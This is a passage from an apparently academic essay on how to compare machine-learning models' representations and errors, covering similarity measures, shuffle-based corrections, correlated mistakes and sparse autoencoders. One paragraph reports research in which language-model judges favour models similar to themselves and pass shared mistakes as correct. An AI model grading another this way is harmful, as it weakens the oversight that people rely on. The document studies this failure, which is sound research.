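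*Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025) also suggests that architecture matters. It compares models of the heart's electrical activity and finds that two transformers are very similar to each other, while a purely convolutional network is unlike the rest. One such case can't establish that architecture is the cause, because models often differ in several ways at once. Among the 18 chest X-ray models, the only public one trained on labels was also the only convolutional network and the smallest, so its low agreement with the others could be due to its training, its architecture or its size.

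A network's architecture can also separate inputs before any training. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) examines networks that process data from time projection chambers, which record the tracks of charged particles. The study fitted simple classifiers to the networks' representations and compared the results with always guessing the most common kind of event. In all 16 combinations of architecture and task, the untrained network's improvement over guessing was larger than the further improvement from training. Two networks with the same architecture might therefore agree about these events mainly because the architecture already separates them. The study's convolutional networks represented the events differently from networks designed to process sets of points, even where classifiers did about equally well with both.

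### Eighteen names, nine lineages

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared 18 public models, eight of which follow one training recipe, DINOv2. Two more have CLIP's weights or started from them, and another two started from a network called SigLIP. Counting each group once leaves nine lineages. For each of the five kinds of medical image, the two most similar models shared a recipe or starting weights. UNI and Phikon-v2, for example, come from different organisations but both use the DINOv2 recipe on tissue images. They shared 0.603 of their neighbours on such images, twice the average.

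The effects of earlier training can last. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports that small networks with different training histories came to perform alike after training on the same handwritten digits, but their representations still depended on those histories after 50,000 updates. Large models may behave differently, but further training alone is no reason to assume that two models adapted from one base have become independent of it.

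The networks in the X-ray experiment also all started from DINOv3. After training, they shared at most 0.146 of their neighbours with it, but two networks can both move far from the same starting point in the same direction. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore trained one network per objective from random weights. For three of the five objectives, this network was more similar to the networks that started from DINOv3 and were trained with the same objective than to those trained with other objectives. This was not the case for self-distillation and label supervision, and the difference across all five objectives was not statistically significant. Some of the high agreement in the first table may therefore depend on the common starting point.

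Networks can agree because they share a random seed, which has nothing to do with lungs. Pairs of image–image contrastive networks trained on entirely different patients with the same seed shared 0.780 of their neighbours, while pairs trained on the same patients with different seeds shared 0.594. There were only two pairs of each kind, but the difference is large.

Learners can also inherit mistakes from each other without sharing weights. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note that developers increasingly use one language model to label the training data of another. If the first model mislabels a bird, the second learns the mistake. Comparing the two models' architectures would not reveal the connection, and developers often keep the details of their training data private.

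### Why mistakes reveal dependence

A teacher who suspects two pupils of copying looks at their wrong answers, because two good pupils will give mostly the same right answers anyway. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly, and every question has one right option and three wrong ones. The first column below shows what to expect if the models err independently and choose among the wrong options at random. The second shows a case where they share some source of error.

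| | Independent | Partly dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 830 |
| Only one right | 180 | 140 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3 | 24 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 7 | 6 |
| Agreement on all questions | 81% | 85% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 33% | 80% |

The shared source of error hardly changes overall agreement, but it more than doubles agreement on the questions both models get wrong. Those questions are also relevant to how often learners would agree on something false, which is the hardest part of the likelihood ratio to estimate.

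Goel and colleagues devised a measure that allows for accuracy, called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. In the example it is 0.813, and the observed agreement of the partly dependent models is 0.854, so κ is 0.041 / 0.187, or 0.22. An earlier measure, error consistency, records only whether each model was right or wrong. If the two models had given different wrong answers to all 30 questions they both failed, error consistency would stay at 0.22, while CAPA would fall to 0.09. CAPA can also use the probability a model gives each option, not just its first choice. Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

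Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models agree when they are wrong. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, which answered questions with more options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

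Shared wrong answers can reveal undisclosed connections between models. Two Llama models, one apparently built from the other, gave the same answer to 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was 99.87 per cent for a Google model and one from the company Writer, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, used shared errors to build a taxonomy of how language models are related.

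Sharing a company or an architecture explains only part of the agreement between models. In the larger set, two models of average accuracy from different companies, with different base architectures, still agreed in about 40 per cent of the cases where both were wrong. Coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about 8. In the smaller set, coming from the same company added only 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more. Choosing models from different companies therefore removes little of the dependence, especially among the best models.

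However, random choice is too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If independent models that err choose among three wrong options with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they will agree 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54 per cent of the time, not far below the 60 per cent that Kim and colleagues found. For someone relying on agreement, though, a plausible wrong answer is as much of a problem as copying.

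If the answer key is wrong, though, models that agree on the correct answer will appear to share an error. Such mistakes in the key could also contribute to the trend with accuracy. Suppose the key is wrong for 3 per cent of questions and the models answer those questions correctly. These questions make up 7.5 per cent of apparent errors for models that score 60 per cent, but 30 per cent for models that score 90 per cent.

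Forecasting errors are even harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula for the effective number of learners, the three models would count as about 1.2 learners. But forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even if the forecasters have not influenced each other. If three strangers each give a fair coin roughly a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, their errors on every toss will all be about 0.5 in the same direction, and the correlation will be close to 1 because they are predicting the same coin.

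Correlated mistakes matter most when one model checks another. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark that mistake as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade other models' answers without seeing the right ones. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51 per cent to 41.

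## How the similarity measure shapes the result

Unlike answers to a multiple-choice question, two representations can match in some respects and differ in others, so researchers need a formula to reduce the comparison to one score. The choice of formula can change the conclusion. The trend that Borrell and colleagues found across telescopes, for example, appeared when they counted shared neighbours but mostly not when they used CKA.

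### Three measures and what changes them

Suppose two learners each map the same *n* inputs to vectors. The usual first step is to subtract each learner's average vector from all its vectors, so that shifting them all by the same amount doesn't affect the comparison. Let *X* and *Y* be the resulting tables, with one row per input.

CKA compares the two learners' kernels. If *K*ᵢⱼ is the inner product of inputs *i* and *j* in *X*, and *L*ᵢⱼ is their inner product in *Y*, then

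CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. This is the linear version, which most researchers use.

The Procrustes distance measures how badly one set of vectors fits the other after the best possible rotation or reflection, *Q*:

*d* = min ‖*X* − *YQ*‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A common way to turn the distance into a similarity is 1 − *d*/‖*Y*‖, which equals 1 for a perfect fit and can be negative for a poor one.

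The mutual nearest neighbours score (mKNN) is the share of neighbours that the learners have in common. If *N*ₓ(*i*) and *N*ᵧ(*i*) are the *k* inputs closest to input *i* in each representation, then

mKNN = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*ₓ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵧ(*i*)| / *k*

| Change to one learner's vectors | CKA | Procrustes | mKNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect them all | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply them all by 2 | Same | Changes | Same |
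| Stretch them all along one direction | Changes | Changes | Same if every input keeps its neighbours |
| Move whole groups of inputs | Changes | Changes | Same if every input keeps its neighbours |

Two invented examples show how far the measures can diverge. To keep the arithmetic simple, each learner gives every input a single number. The first example has two cats, two dogs and two trucks as inputs. One learner puts the cats at about 0, the dogs at about 1 and the trucks at about 10. The other puts the cats at about 0, the trucks at about 1 and the dogs at about 10. Both learners place inputs of the same kind next to each other.

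In the second example, one learner puts three mountain birds at 0, 1 and 3, and three coastal birds at 100, 101 and 103. The other puts the same mountain birds at 0, 3 and 1, and the same coastal birds at 100, 103 and 101.

| Example | CKA | Procrustes similarity | mKNN (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and trucks swapped | 0.11 | −0.15 | 1 |
| Birds reordered within each group | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0 |

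The first two learners have a perfect mKNN score, although one represents cats as more similar to dogs than to trucks and the other does the reverse. The second two agree almost perfectly by CKA, although no bird has the same nearest neighbour in both. Their mKNN score of 0 would mislead someone who wants to know whether they separate mountain birds from coastal ones.

CKA and Procrustes can also give a low score to networks that make identical predictions, because the linear maps in Roeder and colleagues' theorem can stretch the vectors. Canonical correlation, which Nielsen and colleagues used, is unaffected by these maps, so it can't detect a stretch that makes the vector for a kitten more similar to the vector for a truck than to the vector for a cat.

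### Pictures, captions and a rising trend

The choice of measure has mattered most for the claim that vision models and language models grow more alike as they improve. The best-known evidence is Huh and colleagues' 2024 experiment with captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score, because nobody knew in advance which layers would match. The scores rose with the language models' performance.

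In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić repeated the experiment. They used 1,024 captioned pictures to compare each of 12 language models from three families with each of 17 vision models from five. The raw scores rose again, but they showed that some of this rise could occur even if the models had nothing in common, because the better models were also wider and deeper.

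### Inflation by width and depth

A model's width is the number of components in its vectors. In a wide model, vectors chosen at random are nearly at right angles, so each input is similar to itself and to almost nothing else. If this is true of both learners, their kernels will both have large entries where an input is compared with itself and small entries elsewhere, and CKA will count this resemblance as agreement.

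A similarity measure's null baseline is its average score for unrelated representations. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with *d* independent numbers each, CKA's baseline is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *n* is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, the baseline is 0.2 for vectors of 256 numbers, 0.5 for 1,024 numbers and 0.8 for 4,096. Real representations usually vary mainly along a smaller number of directions, so their baseline should be lower, but it still rises with width. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this increase with pairs of vision models from the same family, which differed only in width.

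The baseline of mKNN doesn't depend on width. If the learners are unrelated, each of an input's *k* neighbours in one representation has a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of being a neighbour in the other. With *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024 inputs, the expected score is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098.

Depth inflates the score because the score comes from the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, while two with 32 layers have 1,024. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,024 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller. It affects both CKA and mKNN, although mKNN has a much lower baseline.

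### Correcting a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by finding out what the same procedure gives when the pictures and captions don't belong together:

1. Compare every layer of the vision model with every layer of the language model, and keep the highest score, *T*.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each picture is paired with a caption chosen at random. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
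3. Compare all the layers again and keep the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 500 times.
5. Put the 500 shuffled scores and *T* in order from lowest to highest. The threshold, τ, is the 476th of these 501 scores, which about 5 per cent of them exceed.
6. The corrected score is (*T* − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if *T* is below the threshold.

Suppose one pair of models has a raw similarity score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, while a pair of wider models has a raw score of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.625. Both pairs have a corrected score of 0.20, so the wider pair no longer appears more similar. A perfect match still has a corrected score of 1.

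The search for the best layers has to be repeated for each shuffle. When Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, unrelated models with more layers still scored higher. The method also assumes that any caption could have gone with any picture if the two models were unrelated. If the test set contains many pictures of the same bird, for instance, the researcher has to keep those pictures together when shuffling.

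To see whether the trend survived, they calculated the correlation between each measure's scores and the language models' capability, before and after the correction.

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with self-similarities removed | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

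The correction removes much of the trend in CKA, but all 204 pairs still scored significantly higher than shuffled pairs, by both CKA and mKNN. It is unclear how much of the trend is left, because the two versions of CKA give correlations of 0.45 and −0.01 after a correction that should have removed the inflation from both. These correlations are also less precise than they would be with 204 independent pairs, since the pairs share the same 12 language models. All 12 date from 2023 or earlier, and the trend may be different among the far more capable models of 2026.

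Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a weaker form of the Platonic one, because models with the same overall arrangement must also have the same neighbours. That reasoning holds for a perfect match but can fail badly for a near match, as in the six-bird example, where CKA is 0.999 and mKNN is 0. High agreement on either measure therefore doesn't guarantee high agreement on the other.

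### Relations and distances

CKA and mKNN differ in two ways at once. CKA takes in all pairs of inputs, while mKNN takes in only close ones. CKA also depends on how similar two inputs are, while mKNN depends only on which inputs are closest. In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, by Junwon You and three colleagues, argued that Gröger and colleagues had mistaken the second difference for the first. It tests the two separately:

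| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Relations only | Which inputs are nearest neighbours | Which links connect the whole set |
| Relations and distances | The same neighbours, at similar distances | The same links, of similar length |

The global test uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every input. The algorithm links the two closest inputs, then keeps adding the next shortest link, skipping any between inputs that are already connected, until all the inputs are connected. A set of 1,024 inputs needs 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that two learners' trees have in common. In the example with the dogs and trucks swapped, the trees share the three links within pairs but neither of the two links between pairs, so the score is 0.6.

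To bring in distances, Junwon You and colleagues keep the same links and give each shared one a weight of

exp(−|log *D*₁ − log *D*₂| / τ)

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are its lengths in the two representations, after rescaling. This τ has nothing to do with the threshold in the shuffling test. It sets how closely the lengths have to match. If one length is 10 per cent greater than the other, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1, for 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and for less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01.

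All four tests used the same 204 pairs of models, and the scores were corrected by shuffling. The correlations below are between the score and the language model's size, averaged over model families.

| | Relations only | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of score kept, local | 100% | 86% | 39% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Share of score kept, global | 100% | 83% | 35% | 5% | 0.2% |
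| Correlation with size, local | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Correlation with size, global | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The scores in the first two rows must fall from left to right, because a stricter weight lowers any score unless the distances match exactly. The correlations also fell at both scales, which was not guaranteed, since shrinking every score by the same factor would leave the order of the models unchanged. This supports the view that the models agree more on relations than on distances.

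The strictest settings add little to this case. At τ = 0.0001, two lengths must agree to within about 0.01% to contribute much to the score, and a score based on so few links will be noisy whether or not distances are converging. The results at τ = 0.1 are more informative, though mixed. The correlation with language-model size had already roughly halved, but the correlation with vision-model size was still 0.71 locally and 0.72 globally.

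The evidence for global agreement is also weaker than it looks. Each input's link to its nearest neighbour belongs to the minimum spanning tree, and 1,024 inputs have at least 512 such links, so at least half of the supposedly global structure is local. This overlap helps explain why the local and global scores have a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs. Junwon You and colleagues acknowledge that individual links may be short, but point out that the tree still has to connect distant groups. Counting only the links between groups would better test whether models arrange those groups similarly.

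Agreement on relations is more relevant to natural categories than agreement on exact distances, because two learners can both recognise cats as a group even if one places them twice as far apart as the other does.

### What shuffling cannot rule out

A corrected score is evidence against only one rival explanation, that the two learners' representations of the inputs are unrelated. It does not rule out others, such as a shared confound, because shuffling destroys every link between the two sets of vectors, including any that come from a confound.

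Suppose a researcher has photographs and recordings of 1,000 birds, half from the mountains and half from the coast. One learner sorts the photographs only by snow, the other sorts the recordings only by wind, and both arrange the birds within each half arbitrarily. With *k* = 10, they will share about 10/499 of their neighbours, or 0.020. After shuffling, they will share about 10/999, or 0.010, varying by only about 0.001 between shuffles. The real pairing will almost certainly score higher than all 500 shuffles, although neither learner has detected anything about the birds. If snow and wind both increase with altitude, the learners could also agree on the order of the mountain birds, and the score would be much higher.

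It can help to shuffle the recordings only among birds from the same habitat. Agreement about habitat then remains in the shuffled scores and raises the threshold, so the corrected score reflects only what the learners share beyond habitat. But if all the mountain birds belong to one suspected species and all the coastal birds to the other, the correction also removes any agreement about species. No correction can separate two causes that always occur together in the test set, so the researcher needs recordings of different birds, or of the same birds in different places.

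Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues mixed known amounts of agreement into artificial data. This test has a similar limit, because it shows how much shared structure a measure can detect but not where that structure came from.

### Sixteen language models

As with the chest X-rays, untrained networks are a more demanding baseline than shuffled inputs. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, included an untrained baseline in their study of 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded each model's representation at the last word or symbol of the problem. Most of their results are averages over all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

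Untrained versions of these models were more alike than the trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. Width can't be the whole explanation, because the share of common neighbours, which width does not inflate, was also higher before training (0.592 compared with 0.435). Perhaps random weights preserve simple properties of a problem, such as its length, in much the same way in every model.

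Usama and Chang infer that training makes models less similar, and that the agreement left afterwards comes from shared architecture and shared statistics of language. The first claim follows from the scores, at least for these problems, but the second doesn't, because trained models could agree about different things from untrained ones. For example, two models might both group problems by length before training and by topic afterwards, though less consistently. Comparing each trained model with its own untrained version would help to show whether the agreement was left over or new. If the trained models' shared neighbours were mostly the ones they had before training, architecture would be the more likely cause.

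Shang and colleagues found almost no similarity between untrained networks, so this baseline depends heavily on the models, the inputs and the measure. Researchers have to calculate it for each comparison.

Usama and Chang also compared early layers with late ones. They split each model at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode problems similarly but reason about them differently.

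The drop is large, but it is only indirect evidence about reasoning. A language model's last layers prepare its next token (a word or part of a word), and the models come from eight families that divide text into tokens differently. They could therefore differ in these layers even if they solved the problem by the same steps. CKA also responds to stretching, so it can be low for two models that make the same predictions.

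### The choice of test inputs

The same two learners can agree or disagree depending on the inputs. In the six-bird example, CKA is 0.999 on all six birds but 0.02 on the three mountain birds alone. Almost all the agreement was about the gap between the two groups, which the smaller test set doesn't contain. Varied inputs will therefore tend to produce high CKA between any learners that can tell obviously different things apart.

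The number of inputs also affects mKNN. In a set of 1,024, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent. In a set of a million similar pictures, they would be the closest 0.001 per cent, and might differ from the original only in lighting or pose. Two learners that agree about kinds of animal could disagree at this finer level.

Usama and Chang's most surprising result seems to depend partly on the inputs. They found that models were more alike on hard problems, which at most four of the 14 models solved, than on easy ones, which at least ten solved. CKA was 0.897 for the hard problems and 0.830 for the easy ones, and the pattern was the same for shared neighbours. If models agreed because they grasped the world correctly, one would expect them to be more alike on the easy problems. Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over the words of a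 hard problem, which would blur the differences between models.

These scores aren't corrected for vector width. The vectors have thousands of numbers and were compared on only about 200 problems, so the absolute scores are probably inflated. But the two groups were similar in size (201 and 224 problems), so width would have inflated both groups' scores by about the same amount and can't easily explain the difference between them.

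The mix of subjects is a more serious concern.

| Subject | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy problems |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Common sense | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |
| All subjects together | +0.067 |

The average of the four separate differences is only 0.02. If the hard problems covered a more varied mix of subjects than the easy ones, models could have scored higher on them just by telling a mathematics question from a science question, as the learners did with mountain and coastal birds. The pattern still holds within science and within misconceptions, so mixing subjects doesn't fully explain the result, but in mathematics the pattern reverses. Usama and Chang attribute the reversal to the fact that few methods give the right answer in arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they note that they proposed this after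 seeing the data.

Test inputs should therefore vary in the respect under investigation and be as similar as possible in others.

### What a representation is about

Even if two learners have identical kernels on every photograph in a well-chosen test set, it doesn't follow that either represents species. Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren develop this objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (July 2026), using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

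Suppose an internal state becomes active when a dog is in view, and occasionally when a horse is in view in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and never be mistaken. A record of when the state is active can't settle which, because its activity is the same either way. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A related difficulty is that the dog, the light reflected from it and the pattern on the retina all precede the state, and correlation alone doesn't single out one of them as what the state is about.

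Many philosophers hold that the content of a state depends on its function. According to teleosemantic theories, developed by Ruth Millikan and others, a state represents dogs if it evolved to help an animal respond to dogs, so it is in error when a horse activates it. Networks did not evolve, but Nicholas Shea's version of the theory allows functions to come from learning and feedback too. Content also depends on what the rest of the system does with the state.

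Landau and Keren conclude that similarity scores can't show that models represent reality, because the scores measure only how internal states vary with inputs. They recommend studying what a representation does when the model performs a task. They also treat the inflation of scores by width as a practical instance of Fodor's problem, but the two problems seem different. Correcting for width removes chance agreement, but it wouldn't help determine whether a state represents dogs or dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, because the scores would be exactly the same in either case.

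The objection has little force against the modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, which leaves open what the underlying reality is like.

Experiments can solve part of the disjunction problem. If a learner's state might be about a species of mountain bird or about the snow around it, the researcher can show the learner a bird of that species on a beach. Each such test can separate two candidates that the earlier inputs confounded. Photographs could not separate other candidates, such as the bird and its appearance. That ambiguity makes little difference to whether a division among birds is natural, because a boundary between two species would normally show up in either description.

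Testing how a model uses its representations can also show when models share information without using it. Usama and Chang trained a classifier to predict from one model's representations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions that the classifier relied on, only 5.5 per cent of the models' answers changed on average, even in the more sensitive of two versions of the test. They take this as evidence that models share information about correctness without using it. The evidence is weak, because an improvement of three percentage points suggests that there was little shared information to remove. The same method could still test whether a bird classifier uses the division that its representations contain.

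### When several measures agree

Researchers often report several similarity measures and are more confident in a result that appears in all of them. This is derivational robustness analysis, because every measure is computed from the same vectors. A second measure adds no observations of the world. At best, it shows that the result doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the first.

Two similarity measures can separately confirm a result only if their formulas differ. Gröger and colleagues point out that the RV coefficient, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s, is identical to linear CKA once the vectors have been centred. After correction, the RV coefficient's correlation with capability fell from 0.92 to 0.31, while CKA's fell from 0.86 to 0.45. These figures differ only because the RV coefficient was calculated for 48 of the 204 pairs, so the two results should not count as separate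 confirmations. Several of the other measures in the study are variations on shared neighbours and should not count as fully separate either.

On Schupbach's account, a second measure is useful if some rival explanation predicts that it will give a different result. mKNN meets this condition because its baseline doesn't depend on width. If width alone had caused the rising trend in CKA, mKNN would have shown no such trend. The trend in mKNN is therefore good evidence that width was not the only cause, and much better evidence than a trend in another global measure whose baseline depends on width.

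Choosing among measures can inflate a result, just as searching over layers does. With a dozen measures available, one may show a trend by chance, and a researcher who reports only that one will overstate the evidence. She can avoid this by choosing the measure before seeing the scores, or by repeating the choice each time she reruns the analysis on shuffled data.

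## What disagreement among learners shows

Suppose a researcher has settled on a similarity measure, and four of her five learners divide the birds into two species while the fifth does not. There may still be two species, because a learner can miss a real category for reasons unrelated to whether it exists.

### Five causes of disagreement

The fifth learner's sensor may not detect anything that distinguishes the category. If the two species look different but sing alike, no learner trained on recordings can separate them. The learner may also be too weak or undertrained, like the energy models that represented unfamiliar molecules poorly.

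Another possible cause of disagreement is the training objective. Suppose a network learns to match two altered copies of each picture, and the alterations include random changes of colour. Colour doesn't help it find the match, so training tends to remove colour from the representation. Two species that differ only in colour will then be grouped together, even though the camera recorded the difference and the network is powerful enough to use it.

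The learner may also separate the species well but get a low score, because the measure is strict and the learner orders the birds within each species differently from the others. Finally, the fifth learner may be right, and the other four may have divided a single species based on the snow in the photographs.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The measure is too strict | Apply a more tolerant measure to the same representations | The groups match without any new training |
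| The learner is too weak or undertrained | Keep the data and objective, but train for longer or use a larger network | The division appears |
| The objective leads the learner to discard the category | Keep the data and network, but change the objective | The division appears, although longer training on the old objective did not produce it |
| The sensor carries no trace of the category | Train a strong learner to predict the division from this sensor's data, then try it on new birds | It does no better than chance, but the other four learners keep the division when their photographs contain no snow |
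| The category belongs to the other learners | Retrain the other four without the snow | They lose the division |

The researcher should test the measure first, because this requires no new training. But a measure can also be too tolerant. A classifier fitted to the fifth learner's representations may find almost any division she chooses, so she should check how well it does on arbitrary ones.

The last two causes are the hardest to tell apart, because the recordings would be the same whether a species sings like its neighbour or does not exist. She therefore has to test the other four learners as well as the one that disagrees. If the four keep the division without the snow, they may still share some other influence she has not thought of.

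She also has to rule out mistakes and bad luck. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024), in *Persistent Evidential Discordance*, separate isolated errors and random noise from bias, which keeps pushing a result in the same direction. Retraining the fifth learner from several random starts will usually reveal bad luck but not bias.

### What a miss is worth

In the earlier model, a learner reports a division with probability 0.9 if there are two species and 0.3 if there is one, so a failure to report one has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.7, or 1/7. A learner that could not have detected the division will report none in either case, so its failure to report one has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence about the number of species.

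Often the researcher will not know which kind of learner she has. If she thinks it is as likely as not to be capable, the ratio is

(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.55 / 0.85 ≈ 0.65

This is much weaker evidence than 1/7, so she has reason to find out whether the learner is capable. She cannot do this by checking whether it finds two species, because the existence of two species is in dispute.

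Physicists faced this difficulty after 1969, when Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves. His detector was an aluminium bar 1.5 metres long, and theory predicted that a wave would make it vibrate by less than the diameter of an atomic nucleus. By 1972 other laboratories were reporting results, and many had found nothing. Nobody knew how strong the waves should be, so each side could blame the other's equipment. The only sure sign of a working detector was the correct result, and the physicists disagreed about what that was. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the *experimenter's regress*.

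Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros observe that a successful detection needs all the assumptions behind an experiment to be true, while one false assumption can cause a miss. Someone who reports a miss therefore has to show that the procedure would have detected the phenomenon if it existed. This is fairly easy with learners, because the researcher can try the fifth learner on pairs of known species that differ about as slightly as the suspected ones, or add a faint artificial mark to half the birds. If the learner finds such divisions nine times in ten, the researcher has some justification for the figure of 0.9.

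### When four reports and a miss are better than five reports

If the five learners are independent, a miss is costly. Five reports have a ratio of 243, while four reports and a miss have a ratio of 3⁴ / 7, or about 11.6. But earlier, a shared confound with a probability of 0.1 reduced the ratio for five reports to 6.2. That confound made every learner report the division, so a single miss proves that it was absent. The probability of this pattern of four reports and one miss is then

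if there are two species: 0.9 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0590

if there is one: 0.9 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 ≈ 0.0051

Each line starts with 0.9, the probability that there is no confound. This factor cancels, so the ratio is again about 11.6. Starting from even odds, the researcher reaches 92 per cent with one dissenter, compared with 86 per cent when all five agree.

This reversal depends heavily on assuming that the confound always misleads a learner. Suppose instead that, when the confound is present, each learner reports the division with some fixed probability, whether or not the division is real.

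| Chance that the confound makes each learner report the division | Ratio for five reports | Ratio for four reports and one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.2 | 11.6 |
| 99% | 6.4 | 9.9 |
| 96% | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 90% | 9.6 | 5.6 |

If the confound is less than about 96 per cent reliable, unanimity is again the better evidence. Real confounds such as snow are seldom that reliable, so the researcher should not usually welcome a dissenter for this reason.

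The calculation also assumes that the confound would have affected the dissenter. Suppose the fifth learner is capable but was trained on photographs without snow. Its miss then cannot rule out that snow misled the others. With a confound that never fails, the four reports have a ratio of 6.4, and the miss divides this by 7, leaving 0.92, which is slight evidence against two species. If the fifth learner could not have detected the division at all, the ratio stays at 6.4. A four-to-one vote can therefore give a ratio of 11.6, 6.4 or 0.92, depending on which kind of learner dissented.

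### Different features from different random starts

Learners can disagree even when they differ only in their random starting values. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It turns each vector of activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, then tries to rebuild the vector from the list. Many researchers hope that each position in the list, called a latent, corresponds to one feature the larger network really uses.

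Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. Each latent has one vector for reading the activity and another for rebuilding it. Using each type of vector separately, they paired latents across the two autoencoders to make the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

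The two autoencoders trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared 42 per cent of them. The two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30 per cent. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

The unmatched latents were harder to explain on average than the shared ones, but they were not all noise. One clearly responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words.

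Both members of a pair had the same sensor and objective, so neither can have caused the difference on its own. Undertraining may have contributed, since longer training increased the overlap. Several sets of features could also have met the objective almost equally well, so that chance decided between them. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to this. Autoencoders trained with an older penalty on active latents agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of latents active.

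The measure may also have been too strict. Suppose one autoencoder has a single latent for birds of prey, and the other has three, for eagles, hawks and owls. If the three directions are at right angles and the single one lies midway between them, its cosine with each is 1/√3, or 0.58. All four latents would then count as unmatched, although the two autoencoders draw compatible distinctions. Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same results when they let each latent match its nearest neighbour, but that check would not catch such a split. The overlap did fall as the number of latents rose, as it would if latents were splitting.

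Some researchers conclude that an autoencoder's features usefully divide up a network's activity but do not list everything the network uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly argues that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

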